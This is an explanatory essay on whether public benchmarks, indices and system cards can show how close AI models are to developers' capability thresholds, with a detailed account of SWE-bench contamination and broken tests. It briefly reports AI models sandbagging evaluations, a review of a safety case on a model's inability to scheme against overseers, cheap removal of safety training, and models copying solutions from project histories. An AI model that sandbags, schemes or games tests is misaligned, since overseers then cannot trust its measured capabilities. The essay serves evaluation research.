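# Can public benchmarks show how close AI is to capability thresholds?

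## What are capability thresholds, and what can outsiders see?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Most large developers now have a policy based on such thresholds, and they run the relevant tests largely in private. Outsiders rely on public material such as test scores, indices, downloadable models and the companies' own reports.

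OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In this kind of exercise, the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A reader who wants to know whether the newer model is dangerous might ask whether a score of 76% meets the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High for hacking ability.

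OpenAI announced that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", but it did not treat the number as settling whether any model had reached that level. The first difficulty is how developers word the thresholds.

### How three developers word their thresholds

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts twelve developers with such policies. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover much the same dangers in rather different terms.

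OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model can reach the higher level, Critical, by finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and building working exploits for them, using tools but without human intervention. It can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

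OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them while it is still in development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified them. The harm at issue is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the Critical level two weeks later, when it placed its model Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*.

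Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2). CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

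CB-2 concerns novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes design and deploy such a weapon end to end, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial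 part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

"Double" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the input to research does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

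Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the one for hacking in a single line: the model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people achieve, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world with no generative AI.

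These definitions describe effects in the world and include no percentages. They specify a kind of person or team, a target, an amount of harm, and often a baseline for comparison, none of which a test score includes. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, Anthropic's for novel weapons is one with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's for helping novices with biological weapons is the set of tools available in 2021. Even a perfect measurement of the model alone would not show how much it adds to such a baseline. A model could answer every question on a virology exam and add little because a novice could get equally far with a search engine, while a model with a middling score could add a great deal by supplying the one step the novice could not manage.

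Two thresholds in the same field can also depend on different things. OpenAI's Critical level depends mostly on what a model can do to hardened systems, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which is affected by attackers and defenders as well as the model. A finding that a model has reached OpenAI's threshold therefore doesn't establish whether it, or any other model, has reached Google DeepMind's.

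None of the three developers claims to have a test score that settles whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide this. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI comes closest to a measurable standard, because it tracks a danger in this way only if it can find tests that closely follow the potential for harm. But it uses the results as indications that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

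The definitions of thresholds also change. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold because readers could have taken the old text to mean doubled researcher productivity, and in May it revised its threshold for novel weapons, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). A claim that a model is close to a threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version of the policy.

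### What outsiders can observe

A public proxy is publicly available evidence that people use instead of measuring a capability directly. About seven kinds are in common use.

The most familiar evidence available to outsiders is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A benchmark result records how many of those tasks a model completed on a particular occasion with a particular harness (or scaffold), the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so the score measures the model and harness together.

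Composite indices combine results from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates a single score for each model. The scores show how models compare with one another, even when they were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

A time horizon expresses benchmark results as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR publishes the most widely cited series. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Readers can mistake the two hours for the time the model itself spends on the tasks, which may be minutes.

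Open-weight models let outsiders examine a model directly instead of relying on reports about it. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run their own tests and retrain the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. This makes safeguards easier to remove, but it also lets outside testers measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. Researchers can also build a public-proxy implementation, which recreates a frontier company's system or workflow from public models and tools. In either case, they observe what is possible with public components and have to argue separately about what private ones can do.

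Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, so estimating a model's ability from it requires knowing how much ability a given amount of compute produced when the model was trained.

System cards are the test reports that developers publish about their models. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has promised to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier release. Of all the proxies, system cards address the thresholds most directly, because in them the developer reports on the thresholds themselves. They are also the least independent, because the same company chooses the tests, runs them and decides how much to publish.

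The last type of evidence is usage and productivity figures, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes or the growth in a team's output. These figures record what happened at work rather than in a test, so they come closer to measuring AI's effects. But it is hard to tell what caused a gain. A laboratory that ships faster may have a better model, more engineers or more chips, and applying Anthropic's AI research threshold requires separating these causes.

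### Why outsiders depend on substitutes

Developers withhold a good deal about training, mostly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI's chief scientist released some internal measurements of training progress, he wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and that the decision took some consideration. The information developers do disclose is not always useful for assessing capability. For example, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades companies' openness item by item, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards a point because OpenAI names its web crawler and explains how to block it, which helps site owners but not people trying to work out how capable the next model will be.

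The public cannot use some models at all. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the preceding few days. Readers could not check the announcement by testing the model themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also covers some unreleased models.

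The tests and the data behind them are often private as well. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR reviewed the section on AI research with access to the unredacted August report, and listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things it could not share. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

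The gap may be wider for AI research than for weapons or hacking. Google DeepMind reasons that outsiders might put more effort than it does into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, so its tests for misuse have to be conservative. It does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does at machine-learning research, so for those thresholds it may also use its own record of accelerating that work. This seems sensible, but it means that some of the best evidence is in internal records that no benchmark reproduces.

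### Proxies as legal triggers

Some rules base duties on a proxy, the amount of computation used in training, rather than on measured ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Toh and Jain, who give both figures, say compute was chosen because a developer can work it out before training begins, when there is no model to test.

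Toh and Jain also explain that the relation between compute and ability changes as algorithms become more efficient, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was well above it some years ago. They would use compute to set the minimum for how strictly to treat a model, never the maximum. They rank benchmarks as more accurate and more expensive than compute, and tests for specific dangerous capabilities as more accurate and expensive still. A compute threshold works tolerably for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure harm, and the companies subject to such rules still have to describe risks by their effects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, defines the systemic risk of cyber offence by large-scale attacks and lower barriers for attackers.

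OpenAI has lately proposed a different quantity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text: the lower the value, the better the prediction. For a passage of N tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki argued that developers should compare models on this figure and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and calls perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds.

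The idea is attractive because perplexity reflects the result of training, not just the resources used. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but raised two objections. First, perplexity covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now add much of a model's ability afterwards. Second, the value depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and what data it uses, which makes it hard to compare companies. OpenAI's data supports the first objection. On thezvi's reading, perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have shown almost no progress over that period. However, a change in how OpenAI splits text may blur that comparison.

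### Four uses of a proxy

People draw at least four kinds of conclusion from public proxies, and evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another. The least demanding is ranking models, which doesn't require knowing the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. If OpenAI ran the capture-the-flag exercise the same way both times, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76%, against 27% for GPT-5, is strong evidence that it was better at the exercise. Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison when it updates a model, using performance on general benchmarks to help decide whether the new version differs enough to need a full assessment.

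Ruling a threshold in means having good grounds to say that a model has reached it. This requires tasks so close to the threshold that a model without the ability could hardly succeed at them. Capture-the-flag systems are built to be broken into, while OpenAI's High level is about hardened targets and vulnerabilities of operational value. A model could score 76%, or even 100%, on capture-the-flag tasks without having reached that level.

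Ruling out a threshold requires good evidence that a model has not reached it, usually some kind of failure. But a model can fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor tools and too few attempts. Google DeepMind may run a light set of tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that an updated model remains below a threshold. Ruling out a threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that such judgements were becoming "more subjective than we would like".

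Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires the most evidence. It takes a series of scores, a reason to expect the trend to hold, and some way to tell which score corresponds to the threshold. The hacking scores rose 49 points in three months. At that pace they would have reached 100% around the new year, after which the exercise could not measure further improvement, and no score on it marks where High begins. Google DeepMind has a more modest aim, using an "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next scheduled assessment. Forecasting is part of the definition of Anthropic's AI research threshold, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Zinner reports that Anthropic declared that threshold met in November 2026 based on expectations of future models.

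## What would make a public score valid evidence about a threshold?

Suppose a public benchmark contains 50 machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a training script or reproducing a paper's main result, and a new model completes 40 of them. This score is fairly good evidence that the model would complete roughly 80% of other tasks of the same kind. But it is hardly any evidence that the model could replace an AI company's research staff at competitive cost, which is one of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

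In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score. On the prevailing view, validity is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, so it makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark is valid until someone says what they want to conclude from it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

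*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes that line and uses it as the basis of a method for judging claims about AI. Its main rule is that a wider gap between the measurement and the claim requires stronger evidence. The paper gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is close to the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because Olympiad problems often call for similar techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires far more evidence.

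Some theorists, including Denny Borsboom, hold instead that validity is a property of the test, and that a test is valid if the ability in question produces its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider the two views compatible, since one is about what a measurement is and the other is about what people may conclude from it. On either view, readers of benchmark scores have to justify their conclusions.

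### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues divide validity into five kinds, and the claim about replacing research staff could fail on any of them.

Content validity is how fully a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers choose which questions to pursue, design experiments, notice when a result looks too good to be true and decide when to give up on an idea. A benchmark made only of well-specified engineering tasks leaves most of this out, so even a perfect score would be evidence about only part of a researcher's job.

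A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure and nothing else. A model might reproduce a paper's result because its training data included the paper's code, in which case the score partly reflects memory. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) points out that no one can tell from a score alone whether a system has the ability or is exploiting regularities in the tasks. Researchers can also check construct validity statistically, by testing whether benchmarks for the same capability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different capabilities do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that often they do not.

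Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with or predicts an independently measured outcome. For AI research, the outcome might be how much each of several models speeds up a team's progress. If higher-scoring models reliably sped up research more, the benchmark would be useful even if nobody could say exactly which ability it measured. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for tests of harmful uplift. Before researchers extend their findings to very different tasks, the test tasks should predict results on similar ones with an R² above 0.25 on new data, accounting for more than a quarter of the variation. Saturation makes such relationships hard to detect because nearly equal scores cannot predict much.

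External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) identifies two obstacles to it for benchmarks of AI research, realism and cost. The research that matters most happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it, and the computing power needed to imitate it ranges from expensive to impractical. Success on small experiments may not carry over to large ones, where a mistake can waste weeks of work on many chips.

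Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. A developer has a reason to keep a score down if a high one triggers costly safeguards, and to train for the test if a high one attracts customers. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of systemic risk, and they warn that a poor choice of benchmark could create a false sense of security. Not everyone agrees that this is a kind of validity. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that supporting a claim about what a score means is separate from justifying how people use it. On his view, a score could accurately indicate research ability and still be a bad trigger for legal requirements.

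How much each kind of validity matters depends on the claim. Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns outcomes that someone could in principle observe, either AI replacing staff or the rate of progress doubling, so Salaudeen and colleagues would look first for criterion validity. Outsiders seldom have the outcome data. They usually argue from an abstract ability instead, saying that a model that scores well is good at research and will therefore speed it up. This argument needs an account of how the ability relates to the tasks and to the outcome, which Salaudeen and colleagues say often doesn't exist for AI.

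### From a score to a threshold in five steps

A reader who goes from a published score to the conclusion that AI has reached a threshold makes at least five inferences:

1. The score reflects how well the model performs on tasks of this kind.
2. That performance reflects the model's full ability.
3. The tested model represents the frontier, the most capable models in existence.
4. Ability at the tasks produces an effect in the world.
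5. The effect meets the definition of the threshold.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to infer typical performance from a score: the test tasks are independent of the model, they are a fair sample of the kind of task in question, and there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the first condition because the model may have learned the answers in training. Small benchmarks can fail the third. If a model succeeds on 40 of 50 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so its true success rate could plausibly be 70% or 90%.

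Even an accurate measure of performance can understate ability. Testers can't easily tell whether they have done enough to get a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) discusses fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, as evidence of adequate effort, but concedes that better examples might have produced better performance. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Epoch AI adds that a test before release doesn't set an upper limit on ability if a model can improve at a task by attempting it repeatedly.

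Public models' scores can't establish how capable the best models are when the best models are unavailable for testing, as with OpenAI's Astra in August 2026. If a public model can do something dangerous, the best private model very likely can too, but a public model's inability is little evidence about what a stronger model could do.

Inferring real-world effects from task performance often goes wrong because something else in the process limits the result. A model that writes experiments twice as fast adds little if the experiments then wait a week for chips. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. Vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from two major vendors. The tools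 did retrieve the text, but nobody had shown that this prevented hallucinations. Field trials, which observe people working with the system, test this kind of inference more directly.

Someone still has to compare the effect with the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that thresholds may be "fairly abstract", and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on whether a measured capability exceeds a threshold. For Anthropic's threshold, they would need to agree on how fast research would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the cut-off doesn't suit its purpose.

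Good evidence for each step does not guarantee a good argument overall. Reynolds' main point is that studies can be combined in one argument only if they concern the same system, range of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or if someone provides separate evidence to link them where they differ. One study might test a bare model on short coding problems in March, while another measures the output of engineers who use a product built on a later version in June. Together they would not show that higher benchmark scores make engineers more productive, even though both are about AI and coding.

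The argument can fail even when all of these details match. Reynolds imagines one study that finds fewer defects in legal drafts from higher-scoring systems, and another in which lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Combining the two results could mislead, because the 90% is an average across systems. If weak systems mostly invent citations, which lawyers notice, while strong systems mostly leave out relevant cases, which lawyers miss, the average overstates how well review works for the strongest systems. Something similar could happen in AI research if stronger models made fewer but subtler mistakes.

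Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span may be enough to bring down the inference. More evidence for a step that is already sound won't help. Sometimes evaluators can skip the inference by measuring the outcome itself, which Reynolds calls replacement. A company with good records of its own rate of progress could apply much of Anthropic's AI research threshold without any benchmark. Outsiders rarely see such records, so they have to infer the outcome from benchmark scores.

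### How carefully do researchers build benchmarks?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well benchmark makers support such inferences. It reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, all published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from these conferences to 2,189, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

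Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. The other 52.2% were widely accepted, so only about 41% of all the articles (0.782 × 0.522) gave a widely accepted definition.

The choice of tasks was often weaker. A benchmark can include only a sample of the tasks that would count as, say, AI research, and a biased sample can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers used whatever data was easy to get, and for another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and fewer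 than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so readers of the rest often can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. And 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, though that evidence could be as modest as an argument that the tasks resemble real work.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers do eight things: define what they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, disclose the limits of reused data, check for contamination, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the benchmark measures what it claims to. Studying errors seems especially useful for thresholds. Bean and colleagues cite work by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who ran repeated trials and found that the best results came from answers the model was unlikely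 to give. A single attempt would probably have missed that the model could do the tasks at all.

The review's percentages are less exact than they look, because when two reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many of the tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. It shows that weak practices are common in academic benchmarking, but it is uncertain how far this applies to the tests in a particular system card.

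### How much should a result change an estimate?

Suppose an outsider thinks, from other evidence, that a new model has a 20% chance of being past the threshold for AI research. The model then takes a public test, which a model past the threshold would pass 95% of the time and a model short of it would pass 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for a real threshold.

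Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a pass:

P(past | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28%

Of 1,000 such models, 200 are past the threshold and 800 are short of it. In the first group 190 pass, and in the second 480 pass, so only 190 of the 670 models that pass are past the threshold. A pass therefore raises the probability from 20% to about 28%, which is a small change for a test that detects 95% of the models past the threshold. A failure is much more informative. Ten of the models past the threshold fail, as do 320 of those short of it, so a failure lowers the probability to 10 in 330, or about 3%.

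Suppose the testers elicit capabilities poorly, and a model past the threshold fails 30% of the time instead of 5%. If everything else stays the same, a failure lowers the probability that the model is past the threshold only slightly, from 20% to about 16%. In practice, poor elicitation would probably hold back the weaker models too. If their pass rate fell from 60% to 40%, the probability after a failure would be about 11%. Either way, a reader who took the failure at face value would be too confident that the model was safe.

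| Illustrative test | Pass rate, models past the threshold | Pass rate, models short of it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Original test, weak elicitation | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Test that nearly every model passes | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Much harder test | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

If models short of the threshold pass 95% of the time, as models past it do, the probability stays at 20% whatever the result, because the test has become too easy to tell the two groups apart. Although 40% of models past the threshold fail the harder test in the last row, a pass on it is far better evidence, because models short of the threshold rarely pass.

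*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety tests in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. An attack that works on 90% of risky models provides no evidence about whether a model is risky if it also works on 90% of acceptable ones. If it works on only 10% of acceptable models, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed benchmark. That figure assumes that risky models misbehave on one in 1,000 benchmark prompts and acceptable models half as often. Adding more questions is therefore an inefficient way to make up for questions that barely distinguish risky models from acceptable ones.

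Several passes are weaker evidence when they are not independent. Three independent passes on the original test would raise the probability from 20% to about 50%. But two benchmarks may share questions, scoring methods or gaps in what they test, so a model that passes one for the wrong reason may well pass the other too. Reynolds warns that chains of evidence can look better supported than they are when they reuse test items or related models.

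The hard part is finding realistic pass rates, particularly for models past a threshold that few or none have crossed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explores this with a mathematical model. In one scenario, the tests' detection rate falls to 0.1 above a certain level of capability, perhaps because evaluators lack the resources to design new tests. Evaluators then have a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

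Reviewers can apply this reasoning without numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the skills to work secretly against its overseers. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show stealth at the level of top humans on the tasks the company had designed. The two people who did this part of the review valued the discipline it imposed, but the outputs were not directly useful.

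### When an imperfect proxy is still informative

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) judges the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found more harshly than their review does, arguing that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading. But the review recorded what benchmark makers reported, and a benchmark can track an important ability even if its makers never showed that it does. Different validity checks can also give conflicting results for the same benchmarks, as Zhu (2026) found in *One Capability or Many?* when comparing a structural test with a predictive one.

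Salaudeen and colleagues would keep the measurement and narrow the claim based on it. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, shows that this can work well. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers built a new test set for it by following the original method, and found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. ImageNet scores could therefore be used to tell which model was better, even though they were a poor guide to how often a model would be right about other pictures. A threshold, however, is set at a particular level of capability, so an accurate ranking isn't enough to show whether a model has reached it.

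An imperfect proxy is informative about a threshold if its results are noticeably more likely on one side of the threshold than on the other. The reader also needs some idea of the direction of the errors. A careful reader can allow for awkward formatting rules that lower every model's score by about ten points. The benchmark is much less useful if the rules lower some models' scores by thirty points, don't affect others, and nobody knows which models are affected.

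The consequences of a mistake also matter. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers sometimes set a safety buffer by choosing a test result that indicates a model is still some months, or some amount of computing, away from the threshold. The original test in the example would work reasonably well for this. Most of its passes are false alarms, but that may be acceptable if a pass leads only to a more thorough assessment, because the test's failures are so informative. The test would be a bad basis for announcing that a model had crossed the threshold.

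In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among its researchers, one suggests that benchmarks now explain less of what people want to know about AI systems but still add information. Another is more optimistic, because benchmarks can reveal more about more capable models. Both could be right about benchmarks in general, but a particular benchmark can still lose its value. As developers train models on similar tasks, more of the models short of a threshold pass the benchmark, and the 60% in the example rises towards 95%. Anyone who relies on an older benchmark therefore needs to know how recent, weaker models score on it, as well as the newest one.

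## Does a published score show what the tested model can do?

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked it to a capability threshold, the Medium risk level in the company's safety policy at the time. A key part of that level was the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had found that the tests could reject correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

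An inflated score makes a model look closer to a threshold than it is, and a deflated score can hide the fact that a model has already reached it. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because their sizes differ between models and benchmarks.

### Answers seen in advance

Each SWE-bench problem consists of an issue description and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the issue. The model must change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. Those tests were part of the human fix, and the changed code must pass all of them.

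The fixes are public, and many AI developers train on public code, so contamination is likely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

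OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches. All three models could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but OpenAI doesn't say how many points that exposure added to their scores.

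Scores can also rise without any leak. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that if a task is specified precisely enough for a benchmark, developers can also train for it. Much of today's training rewards models for succeeding at tasks that a computer can check, and these tasks increasingly resemble benchmarks. Some platforms are used for both testing and training. Training for a test can also make a model worse at the real job. For example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but is bad practice in a clinic.

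A model trained on thousands of bug fixes probably gets better at fixing bugs. But its score is misleading when readers take it as evidence of a broader skill, such as running a software project that has no tests yet.

Sometimes the test environment contains the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the testers had left each project's full history in place and the model read the later fixes in it. This problem is easier to prevent than contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the benchmark that deletes all history after the original issue and blocks network access.

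### Tests that reject correct answers

In its February audit, OpenAI also looked for faults in the grading. The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description that made the problems extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

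The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For a problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model could fix the issue correctly, name its function something else and fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem came from a human fix for three issues, but the problem description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

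The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, and those are more likely to be flawed. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the slowdown.

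The choice of problems also limited which flaws the audit could find. If a test accepts incomplete work, a model tends to pass it every time, and the problem never enters the sample.

Contamination and defective tests can affect the same problem. A test that accepts only the original programmer's solution is much easier to pass for a model that has memorized that solution. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. This is plausible for the last few points below the ceiling, where most of the remaining problems may be flawed, but the audit is weaker evidence about the large earlier gains.

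OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to it, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

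For this audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined them further, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overly strict tests and missing instructions were common again, but this time OpenAI also reported tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered such lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. It is therefore hard to tell whether the flaws raise or lower a model's score overall.

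Models can pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the best score, 80.3%, must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of those points, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

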